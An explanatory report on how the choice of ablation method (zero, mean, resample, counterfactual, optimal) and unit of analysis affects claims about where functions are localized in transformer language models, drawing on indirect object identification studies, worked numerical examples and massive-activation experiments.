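# How ablation method and unit of analysis shape apparent localization in neural networks

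## What does it mean to say that a function is localized in a network?

Researchers call a function in a neural network localized when disturbing a small part of the network changes that function and disturbing the other parts does not. The function can be anything measurable that the network does, such as recalling which city a landmark is in or picking the right name to finish a sentence. Such claims are common in mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies the internals of trained networks to work out how they produce their outputs. Whether a function appears localized depends on how the researcher disturbs the network and on what counts as a part. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

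### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Between input and output, the model keeps one vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, the stream is the sum of a starting vector, which represents the token itself, and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into logits.

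Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block contains several heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. A head at one token computes weights over that token and the earlier ones (it "attends" to them), takes a weighted average of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total, and a stream of 768 numbers per token. MLP blocks typically have four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, so GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer and about 37,000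 in total.

Heads, neurons and layers are parts that engineers built in. An activation is the set of numbers that a part computes on one input, and a direction is a line in activation space, usually a weighted mix of many neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. So there is no particular reason to expect the 500th entry of the stream to mean anything by itself, and researchers often look for meaningful directions instead. For example, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalization, the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" is the position of the final stream along one fixed direction.

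### From damage to location

This report examines the inference that if disturbing a part changes the behaviour, the function sits in that part. Neurologists reasoned this way long before neural networks existed. Paul Broca tied the loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe in 1861, and physiologists later removed brain tissue from animals on purpose, which they called ablation. Early work on transformers relied more on observation than on intervention. Researchers mapped which tokens each head attends to and read the maps as explanations. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how that practice was criticized in 2019, when several studies found that very different attention maps could yield the same predictions. In the same year, Michel and colleagues, and separately Voita and colleagues, removed heads from transformers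 and found that the models could do without most of them. Vig and colleagues (2020) then replaced activations with values from a different input in a study of gender bias, and Meng and colleagues (2022) used a related method to argue that factual recall concentrates in the middle MLP layers. The procedure has changed little since. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, still uses the two prompts and three runs described below.

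In a network, ablation means replacing a unit's activation during a run so that it no longer carries its usual information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the ablated model as

$$F(x) = M(x \mid do(a = \tilde a))$$

where $M$ is the model, $x$ the input, $a$ the activation under attack and $\tilde a$ the value that the experimenter forces it to take. Everything downstream then computes as normal from the altered value. Activation patching is the case where $\tilde a$ comes from another run of the same model.

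Patching in an activation from another run tests for a more specific function than setting the activation to zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations on this prompt carry many facts at once, such as that the text is English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that a location should come next. Zeroing a part of the model does damage if that part carries any of these facts. Patching in an activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so an effect points to the parts that deal with the landmark.

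### One patching experiment, run by run

The most studied example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The sentence "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary". A simple way to get this right is to list the names so far, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

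The usual yardstick is the logit difference, the score for the correct answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

In an example from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for a software library that many researchers use for this work, the model gives "Mary" a score of 18.09 and "John" a score of 15.35. The difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the effect of any head that raises the score of every name equally. Such a head matters for writing a sensible sentence, but it doesn't affect the choice between Mary and John.

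The experiment itself takes three runs.

1. Clean run. Run the model on the sentence above and save its activations. The logit difference is 3.34.
2. Corrupted run. Change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right continuation becomes "John". The logit difference, still Mary minus John, is now −3.20.
3. Patched run. Run the corrupted sentence again, but at one chosen site overwrite the activation with the one saved from the clean run. Let the rest of the model compute as usual and read off the logit difference.

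To compare sites, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the result on a common scale:

$$\text{normalized effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. Scores can fall outside that range, as when Zhang and Nanda got 1.04 by restoring one internal signal (the "values") of four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Scores near the middle are easy to misread. In the notebook, the averages over eight sentences are 3.55 clean and −3.55 corrupted, so a patch that left the model with no preference between the names would score 0.5.

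The experimenter then repeats the patched run at each site of interest. The TransformerLens notebook sweeps the residual stream over 12 layers and 15 token positions, which takes 180 patched runs. Up to about layer 7, restoring the stream at the second occurrence of the subject's name recovers nearly all of the original behavior. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final token, and no other position matters.

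The setup guarantees part of this apparently very clean localization. The two sentences are identical until the changed name, so the activations before it are identical too, and patching them has no effect. Before the first layer, the only difference is at the changed name, and after the last layer, the prediction depends only on the final position. Nanda makes these points in *Attribution Patching* and adds that the real findings are that the effect moves abruptly from the changed name to the final position and doesn't stop at any position in between. The sweep also tracks where the information about which name came second is located, which does not establish what the model computes from it or where.

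### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

The patched run above restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. One can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda stress is a different test. Restoring shows whether a part is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting shows whether it is necessary to keep the behaviour going, but neither result implies the other.

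In a network where unit C responds only if units A and B are both in their clean state, corrupting A in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary. Restoring A in a corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted, so A is not sufficient. In a second network, C needs only one of the two. Restoring A is then sufficient, but corrupting A does no harm because B is still clean. An experimenter who ran only one of these tests would miss both A and B in one of the networks. The first network is a counterexample to the inference in *PatchLens* that if the patched output does not change, the relevant information lay elsewhere.

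Heimersheim and Nanda also give a toy example with two sequential steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a prediction of "Prize". Corrupting either one breaks the prediction. Restoring the head alone doesn't fix it, because the corrupted prompt lacks "Peace". Restoring the neuron alone does, because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Later components therefore pass a sufficiency test more easily. The residual stream after the last layer is sufficient for everything the model does, but nobody would say that every function is located there.

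A component can be necessary for a task because the network needs it for most tasks. In GPT-2 small, ablating the first MLP block badly damages performance in general, and the TransformerLens notebook warns against treating its large effect on IOI as specific to IOI. Specificity is therefore a separate claim, that ablating a task's units harms that task more than others. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this directly by ablating the units found for one task and scoring the model on all tasks. Removing the units for facts about countries left accuracy at or near 100% in most cases. Removing the units for changing verb forms lowered accuracy on every task, to as low as 62–73%.

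At least one popular method often seems to find parts of a network that are necessary for a task but not specific to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) separately scores the necessity and specificity of circuits, which are small sets of units and connections that supposedly perform a task. For circuits found by EAP-IG, a gradient-based method, necessity averaged 0.56 or 0.59 depending on the ablation, and the specificity gap averaged 0.7 or 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. Removing a task's circuit substantially hurt performance on that task, but it hurt performance on the other tasks about as much.

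Even a part that passes all of these tests may not do what its discoverer thinks it does. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) separates several claims that people make about attention heads. A simple classifier may read information from a head's activation that the model itself never uses. Restoring a head's own clean activation may repair the damage on the same prompt, but the result is stronger if moving that activation into a different prompt also redirects the answer there.

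### Six choices behind every ablation

Miller and colleagues break an ablation experiment on a circuit down into six choices.

1. Granularity: whether the units are layers, heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, or learned features.
2. Component type: whether the experimenter replaces a unit's whole output (a node), what one unit passes to one other (an edge), or a chain of connections (a path). Replacing a node affects everything downstream that reads from it, while replacing an edge affects a single receiver.
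3. Replacement value: zero, noise, an average, or the activation from another input.
4. Token positions: all of them, or only the positions where the circuit supposedly operates.
5. Direction: destroying the clean signal in a clean run, or restoring it in a corrupted one.
6. Set: intervening on the circuit itself, or on its complement, which is everything outside it.

The options they list combine to give 384 procedures, though some make no sense (zeros cannot restore a signal). The last two choices interact. Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head IOI circuit by running clean sentences and ablating the complement, and 87% of the logit difference survived. One could instead run corrupted sentences and restore the circuit's activations. Both procedures seem to test whether the circuit is enough for the task. But Miller and colleagues note that in the second, clean information can also leak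 out through connections outside the circuit, and the effect of those connections is then counted as the circuit's.

They also tabulated what seven earlier studies did. Besides those by Vig, Meng, Wang and their colleagues, these are Conmy and colleagues (2023) on automated circuit discovery, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) on completing Python documentation, Hanna and colleagues (2023) on comparing numbers, and Nanda and colleagues (2023) on recalling which sport an athlete plays.

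| Study | Granularity | Component type | Value from | Token positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | heads, neurons | node | clean run | all | restore | circuit |
| Meng and colleagues | layers | node | clean run | specific | restore | circuit |
| Wang and colleagues | heads | node (path for discovery) | mean | specific | destroy | complement |
| Conmy and colleagues | heads, MLPs | edge | corrupted run | all | destroy | complement |
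| Heimersheim and Janiak | heads | node | clean run | all (specific for discovery) | restore | circuit |
| Hanna and colleagues | heads, MLPs | path | corrupted run | all | destroy | complement |
| Nanda and colleagues | heads, MLPs | path | corrupted run | specific | destroy | complement |

No two rows in the table are the same. Hanna and colleagues' row differs from Conmy and colleagues' in only one column, and from Nanda and colleagues' in only one other. The two best-known localization results are much further apart. Meng and colleagues restored whole layers in corrupted runs, while Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside a set of heads with its average in clean runs. Despite their similar wording, "Factual recall sits in the middle MLP layers" is therefore a claim about what suffices to bring an answer back, while "IOI sits in 26 heads" is a claim about what the model can lose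 and still give the answer. Even within the IOI task, the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovered changed substantially when Miller and colleagues varied these choices of method.

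## What should replace an activation that is removed?

A transformer has no built-in "off" value for its parts. Later layers process any replacement activation as if the part had computed it, so the choice of replacement affects how important the part appears.

### Six replacement values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the common methods in one notation. Let $\mathcal{A}(x)$ be a unit's activation on input $x$, and let $M_{\mathcal A}(x, a)$ be the model's output on $x$ when the experimenter sets that activation to $a$. The cost of an ablation is the average loss of the ablated model, measured against the intact one:

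$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_{\mathcal A}(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

$\mathcal L$ can be any measure of the difference between two outputs. For language models, Li and Janson use the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the table below, $X'$ is another input drawn at random from the same set of prompts, and $\pi(x)$ is a matched prompt that lacks the information under study.

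| Ablation | Replacement for $\mathcal A(x)$ | What it deletes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | everything the unit sent, including its average | nothing |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal A(X')]$ | how this input differs from the average | the average over the reference set |
| Resample | $\mathcal A(X')$ | what is specific to this input | what is constant across the reference set (and it adds details of the other input) |
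| Counterfactual | $\mathcal A(\pi(x))$ | what differs between the two prompts | everything the two prompts share |
| Counterfactual-mean | $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal A(\pi(X'))]$ | how this input differs from the average counterfactual prompt | the average over the counterfactual prompts |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal L(M_{\mathcal A}(X,a), M(X))$ | what is specific to this input | the constant that harms the output least |

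For IOI, $\pi(x)$ is the same sentence with random new names. Wang and colleagues averaged over such sentences, so the "mean ablation" behind their 87% figure is counterfactual-mean ablation in this notation.

The information a mean activation preserves depends on the inputs it is averaged over. A mean over IOI sentences still carries the information that a name comes next, because all of those sentences call for a name, while a mean over general web text does not. Procedures called mean ablation also differ in which activations they average together. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each token position from 20,000 samples, but pooled the late positions because only the longest prompts reach them and an average over so few prompts could reveal which prompt was being run. By contrast, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) replaced the activation of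 every ablated unit with a single number, the average over all units in all layers.

Every method in the table except counterfactual ablation replaces the activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input. Li and Janson call this total ablation. Counterfactual ablation is partial because $\pi(x)$ resembles $x$, so the unit's activation on $\pi(x)$ may still carry useful information about $x$. Adding Gaussian noise to an activation is also partial, since the noisy activation may still carry such information.

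### A worked example

Suppose a unit outputs 9 or 11 with equal chance and later layers subtract 10, so the intact model outputs −1 or +1. The loss is the squared error against that output.

- Zero ablation makes the output −10 every time. The errors are 9 and 11, their squares are 81 and 121, and the average cost is 101.
- Mean ablation sets the unit to 10, so the output is 0 and the error is always 1. The cost is 1.
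- Resample ablation draws the correct value half of the time, at no cost. The other half of the time it is off by 2, which costs 4. The average is 2.
- Optimal ablation looks for the best constant $a$. The cost of a constant is $1 + (a-10)^2$, which is smallest at $a = 10$, where it equals 1.

Under these assumptions, replacing a unit's activation with a constant $a$ increases the loss by the unit's variance plus the squared distance from $a$ to the unit's mean. Only the variance reflects information about the input. A second unit that always outputs 10 carries no such information, and mean, resample and optimal ablation of it all leave the loss unchanged. Zero ablation increases the loss by 100, which makes this unit appear almost as important as the unit that determines the answer.

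The loss caused by counterfactual ablation in this example depends on how the experimenter pairs the prompts. It is 4 if the matched prompt always switches the unit from 9 to 11 or back, and 0 if it never does.

The example also shows how mean and resample ablation are related. If the experimenter estimates the mean from $n$ random inputs, the expected cost is $1 + 1/n$. Resample ablation is the case $n = 1$, and the cost falls towards 1 as the sample grows. Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern in the IOI circuit when they ablated everything outside it. Less of the logit difference survived with resampled values than with means, and more of it survived as they computed the mean from more prompts. (The first difference was statistically significant when they replaced whole nodes, but not when they replaced edges.)

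Mean and optimal ablation agree here only because the later layers are linear and the loss is a squared error. Li and Janson show that the mean is always the best constant under those two conditions, but can be arbitrarily bad without them. For instance, suppose the later layers subtract 10 and take the absolute value. The intact output is then 1 whether the unit outputs 9 or 11, so resample ablation gives a loss of 0, as does a constant of 9 or 11. Mean ablation still gives a loss of 1, because it sets the unit to 10, a value the unit never produces, which changes the output to 0.

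### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from replacing an activation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input that later layers would have used. Spoofing is the harm caused by the information in the new value. That value may fit a different input, so the model responds as if it had received that input. It may also conflict with the activations left unchanged and put later layers into a state that never occurred in training.

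They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one unit to tell them apart. Without the unit's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of one half, for a KL loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the unit's value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label, and the loss is infinite. In the example with 9 and 11, deletion accounts for a loss of 1. Spoofing accounts for the other 100 under zero ablation and the other 1 under resample ablation.

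No total ablation method can have a lower loss than optimal ablation, and the proof is short. Suppose a method replaces the unit's activation with a random value $A$ that is independent of the input $X$. Write $g(a)$ for the average loss when the replacement is the constant $a$:

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal L\big(M_{\mathcal A}(X,a), M(X)\big)$$

Because $A$ is independent of $X$, knowing that $A = a$ does not change the distribution of inputs, so the loss given $A = a$ is just $g(a)$. The method's total loss is the average of this over $A$, and an average cannot be smaller than the minimum:

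$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

Zero and mean ablation set $A$ to a constant, while resample ablation draws $A$ from the unit's own distribution. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement depends on the input.

Since the optimal constant $a^*$ carries no information about the input, any loss that another total method adds beyond $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ must come from spoofing. But $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ may include some spoofing too. As Li and Janson acknowledge, no constant is neutral if every value of a unit strongly suggests some particular input. There is no formula for $a^*$ in a real network, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which may stop short of the true minimum.

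To measure how large the spoofing effect is in practice, they ablated GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks one at a time on the IOI task, using each of the six methods.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual-mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
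| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.907 |
| Average loss over all components | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |

For the median component, about 89% of the zero-ablation loss and two thirds of the mean-ablation loss is due to spoofing. The correlations matter more for localization because they compare how each method ranks the components. Optimal ablation's ranking is the closest to counterfactual ablation's, while zero ablation's is quite different.

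Optimal and counterfactual ablation give similar losses for the median component, but the last row shows that the average counterfactual loss is more than eight times the average optimal loss. The two methods must therefore differ greatly on a few components with high losses. A plausible reason is that counterfactual ablation makes a head that passes on a name pass on a wrong one, which raises the loss more than passing on none. The experiment cannot show which loss is right for those components, because nobody knows their true importance independently of an ablation.

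### Information that never changes

Miller and colleagues found a working transformer with a close equivalent of the unit that always outputs 10. They used Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights, so the researcher knows the algorithm in advance. One of these models, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". It uses only the input, one MLP block, one attention head and the output.

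One edge runs directly from the input to the head, and the model uses it only for the code that marks each token's position. Each position has the same code in every prompt, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another prompt leaves the positional information unchanged, and the model works as before. Under resample ablation, the edge is therefore not part of the circuit. Under zero ablation it is, because erasing the positional code breaks the model.

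This difference distorted an earlier evaluation by Conmy and colleagues, who tested three circuit-finding algorithms on the model and scored them against the edges that are necessary under zero ablation. The algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation of it, and none recovered the full circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted all three to work on edges and scored them against the circuit that is correct under resample ablation. All three then recovered it perfectly.

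Mean ablation could give either result for this edge, depending on how the mean is computed. A separate mean for each position preserves the positional code, while one mean over all positions destroys it by giving every token the same code. Two researchers who both report using mean ablation could therefore disagree about whether the edge belongs in the circuit.

### How much the choice matters in practice

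Several studies found that the choice of constant hardly mattered. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated increasing numbers of randomly chosen attention neurons in four models. They replaced each neuron's activation with zero, its mean, or its most frequent value, which they call peak ablation. With half of the neurons ablated, a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.3% to 47.7% under peak ablation and to 48.7% under both mean and zero ablation. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, fell from 73.0% to 52.6% (peak), 51.1% (mean) and 48.7% (zero).

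Replacing activations with those from other inputs did much more damage, leaving RoBERTa at 16–25% and the vision transformer at 39%. But Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacements from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text and random pixels. This is a harsher test than resample ablation as defined above, which would draw on other examples of the same kind of input. They also chose the neurons at random, so the experiment compares the overall damage from each method and doesn't test whether the methods would identify the same neurons.

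The constants gave similar results because most of the neurons had averages near zero, which makes zero and mean ablation nearly the same intervention. The syntactic agreement study used both methods to ablate the 1% of units most responsive to grammatical sentences, then correlated the resulting drops in performance. The correlation was 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, where the average activation was within about 0.0001 of zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, where the average was often well away from zero. The high correlations are weak evidence that localization is robust, since replacing a unit with 0.0001 instead of 0 barely changes the experiment. Researchers can check the averages before running such a comparison.

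More recent comparisons also tend to find that zero and mean ablation agree. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell by about 41% under zero ablation and 36% under mean ablation, against 6% for five random heads. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which covers five models and six tasks, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80 for two methods of finding the circuit. The neuron circuits also looked more specific under mean ablation. The gap between the damage to a circuit's own task and to other tasks rose from 29.4 percentage points under zero ablation to 36.1 under mean ablation for one method,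 and from 26.8 to 30.7 for the other.

*Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that the first MLP block of GPT-2 small ranks highest for factual recall whether the experimenter replaces its activation with one from a matched prompt, a zero or a mean. Since GPT-2 small depends on this block for almost everything, this agreement is weak evidence that the methods would agree on task-specific parts.

The two studies of selected heads and circuits picked the units first and varied only the replacement used to test them. The choice of replacement matters more when it also guides the search for units. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) trained a small transformer on ten string-editing operations, such as copying a string, reversing it or joining two strings. It then searched for the smallest set of neurons that could perform each operation while a constant replaced the activations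 of all the others. Using zero as the constant produced circuits of similar size to those found using the mean, but with notably different neurons, even where the zero-ablation circuit reproduced the model's behaviour well.

Mondorf and colleagues got the same circuit when they repeated a search with different random seeds, so chance in the search does not explain the differences. The differences were largest for operations on a single string, but the circuits for those operations are also smaller. Small sets overlap less by chance, so part of the contrast between operations may come from size alone.

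The replacement can also change how localized a task appears to be. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, studied how GPT-2 small predicts the last letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". They went through the heads from the last layer to the first, and permanently replaced each one if doing so changed the output by less than a set threshold. With mean ablation, 2 heads and all of the MLP blocks were enough for 100% accuracy, and the model shrank by 33%. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once the model shrank by more than about 20%. Heads hold a third of the parameters in GPT-2 small's layers, so if only heads were removed, a 20% reduction would leave about 58 of the 144. The same behaviour in the same model seems to need 2 heads or several dozen, depending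 on whether the removed heads are replaced with their mean activation or with zero.

These last two studies kept a small circuit and replaced everything else, so the replacement values can do more harm than when only the circuit is removed. Suppose that $k$ independent units like the one in the worked example feed into a sum, and that later layers subtract 10 for each of them. Replacing all of them increases the loss by $k$ with means, $2k$ with resampled values and $100k^2 + k$ with zeros. For 100 units, the increases are 100, 200 and 1,000,100. In a real network, the errors point in different directions and partly cancel, but a test that keeps only the circuit may replace thousands of units at once.

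In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same circuits in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture. The units were single neurons and single channels of attention heads.

| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the circuit: share of predictions that change | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keep only the circuit: share of predictions that survive | 33% | 5% | 3% |

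The choice of ablation method barely affects the first test. In the second, the circuit looks partly sufficient under zero ablation and almost useless under the other two methods.

Here zero ablation gives the best result for the circuit, whereas in the acronym study it gave the worst. Oskin's explanation is that most of what the model writes at a given position lowers the score of the token it ends up predicting. In this model, the opposing contributions add up to about twenty times the net contribution in favour. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes that opposition, so the predicted token can score higher than in the intact model. The reference sets may also help explain the contrast. An average over acronym prompts retains the information that a capital letter should come next, while an average over varied text retains little that helps with any one prediction.

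*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting language models to languages with little training data, also found that keep-only scores varied more under zero ablation. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one comparison set of heads kept about 70% of the full model's accuracy when zeros replaced the outputs of all other heads. Removing the set lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper suggests that such high keep-only scores can reflect redundancy, or the removal of other heads that interfere with the task. A researcher who saw only the 70% figure could conclude that the model performs the task in those heads.

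### The dispute over a default

Researchers disagree about which method should be standard. Zhang and Nanda recommend counterfactual prompts, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. A matched prompt leaves most of the sentence in place, so the new activation conflicts less with the rest of the model. Li and Janson accept this and consider counterfactual ablation perhaps the best of the earlier methods when a good pair of prompts exists.

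One objection to taking the replacement from a matched prompt is that good pairs often don't exist. Each task needs a new pairing, and for broad behaviours it may be impossible to find one. Another objection is that the new activation can spoof, meaning that it gives the model false information. In the worked example, the damage is 4 when a matched prompt always switches the unit's value, although losing the information accounts for only 1. The lack of good pairs is a real limit on the method. Whether spoofing is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the question is which heads carry the identity of a name, then a wrong name that redirects the answer is the effect to look for, and it would be odd to subtract it as an error. If the question is how much worse the model performs without the head, the extra damage is misleading.

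Li and Janson prefer optimal constants, which work for any task and don't need matched prompts. Part of their evidence is that, with 1,000 edges kept for IOI, the best circuits under optimal ablation had 88% lower loss than under resample ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation. The first two figures are weaker support than they look, because for any given circuit the best constants must do at least as well as means or resampled values. The comparison with counterfactual ablation is more informative because that guarantee doesn't cover it.

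Li and Janson also compare the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand with circuits found by automated search. Under the other ablation methods, the search found circuits with fewer edges and 84–85% lower loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. Li and Janson conclude that the hand-built circuit was nearly right and that spoofing had made it look bad. Their conclusion assumes that the manual work found the important parts. The fitted constants may instead help weak circuits so much that the difference between good and bad ones shrinks. Scoring random circuits of the same size would help distinguish the two explanations.

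A fitted constant might also allow the model to do the task in a way it normally doesn't. Li and Janson raise this problem but think it is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. That reply is not fully convincing, because Michel et al. and Voita et al. found that transformers could lose most of their heads and still work. The best constants also depend on which other parts the experimenter has ablated, so search methods that test one edge at a time would have to refit them for every candidate circuit.

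Miller and colleagues argue that no single default is correct, because "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". They recommend zero ablation for a circuit that includes the mechanism for deciding that a name should come next, and mean ablation for a circuit that only selects the right name once that is given. The X-Proportion model supports their view, since both of its circuits are correct but differ over whether working out a token's position counts as part of the task.

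Replacement choices are not necessarily equally good. The evaluation by Conmy and colleagues went wrong because the search and the answer key used different methods. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found a related problem when it compared ways of scoring a model's parts. Gradient-based methods that did well when the test used activations from other prompts did much worse when it used zeros. A ranking of localization methods therefore also needs a stated replacement value.

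Zero ablation does worst by Li and Janson's standard, but some researchers still defend it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, uses it to find out what happens when a group of heads is completely turned off. That is a legitimate question, particularly for someone who wants to delete the heads to save memory. But García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that even then, one can add a deleted head's average output back as a fixed vector, which takes almost no memory.

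*Thinking Sparks!* also reports that its versions of mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. This is a poor reason to prefer zeros, because the larger differences under zero ablation may only show which heads have large averages. The paper interprets its results more carefully, treating a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. The unit that always outputs 10 would also pass that test, though it carries no information about the input.

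## When does the damage come from the replacement itself?

Some of the damage from an ablation is a response to the replacement value rather than to the loss of information. Li and Janson call this spoofing. The problem is most serious when the replacement creates an out-of-distribution activation, an internal state the network does not produce on ordinary inputs. Training never adjusted the later layers to such a state, so their response to it is weak evidence about how they normally work.

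A replacement can create an unnatural state in two ways. The new value may lie outside the range the unit ever produces, as when zero replaces the output of a unit that always outputs 10. Or the value may be ordinary for that unit but never occur alongside the current values of the other units. Resample ablation avoids only the first problem, because it uses values the unit really produced but doesn't match them to the current values of the other units.

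### Values outside the normal range

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure how far a replacement departs from a unit's normal values. They give a language model matched prompts, one with a true statement and one with a false statement, and ask for a verdict. If a neuron's activations on the pair are $a(x)$ and $a(x')$, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, then a replacement value $v$ has the dose

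$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 replaces it with the partner's value. For the unit in the earlier worked example, which outputs 9 or 11, mean ablation is a dose of 0 and resample ablation is a dose of 1 or −1. Zero ablation is a dose of 10 or −10, depending on the input.

In four instruction-tuned models, Ahmad and colleagues found that the doses from zero and mean ablation varied across prompt pairs, and some fell far outside the range from −1 to 1. Mean ablation produced large doses for pairs on which the neuron's two activations barely differed, because the dose formula divides by that difference. On those pairs, the mean can be an ordinary value for the neuron and still produce a large dose.

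The most extreme cases involve massive activations, which *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) described. These are a few entries of the residual stream, at a few token positions such as the first, whose magnitudes exceed 100 and are at least 1,000 times the median. Their values hardly change from text to text. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set these entries either to zero or to their mean at the layer where they first appear, and measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better). The table gives some of their results on Wikipedia text.

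| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

The mean contains no information about the current text, so almost none of the damage under zero ablation comes from lost information. An experimenter who used only zeros on LLaMA-2-7B would conclude that nearly all of its language ability is located in a few numbers. The same experiment has almost no effect on Phi-4, and Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would be badly affected.

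### How normalization spreads a change

Normalization partly explains why changing so few numbers can do so much damage. Before a block reads the residual stream, the model divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, such as its root mean square, and massive activations dominate that measure. In a stream of 100 entries where one is 1,000 and the others are 1, the root mean square is about 100, so each ordinary entry reaches the block as about 0.01. If the experimenter sets the large entry to zero, the root mean square falls to about 1, and every ordinary entry reaches the block about a hundred times larger than usual.

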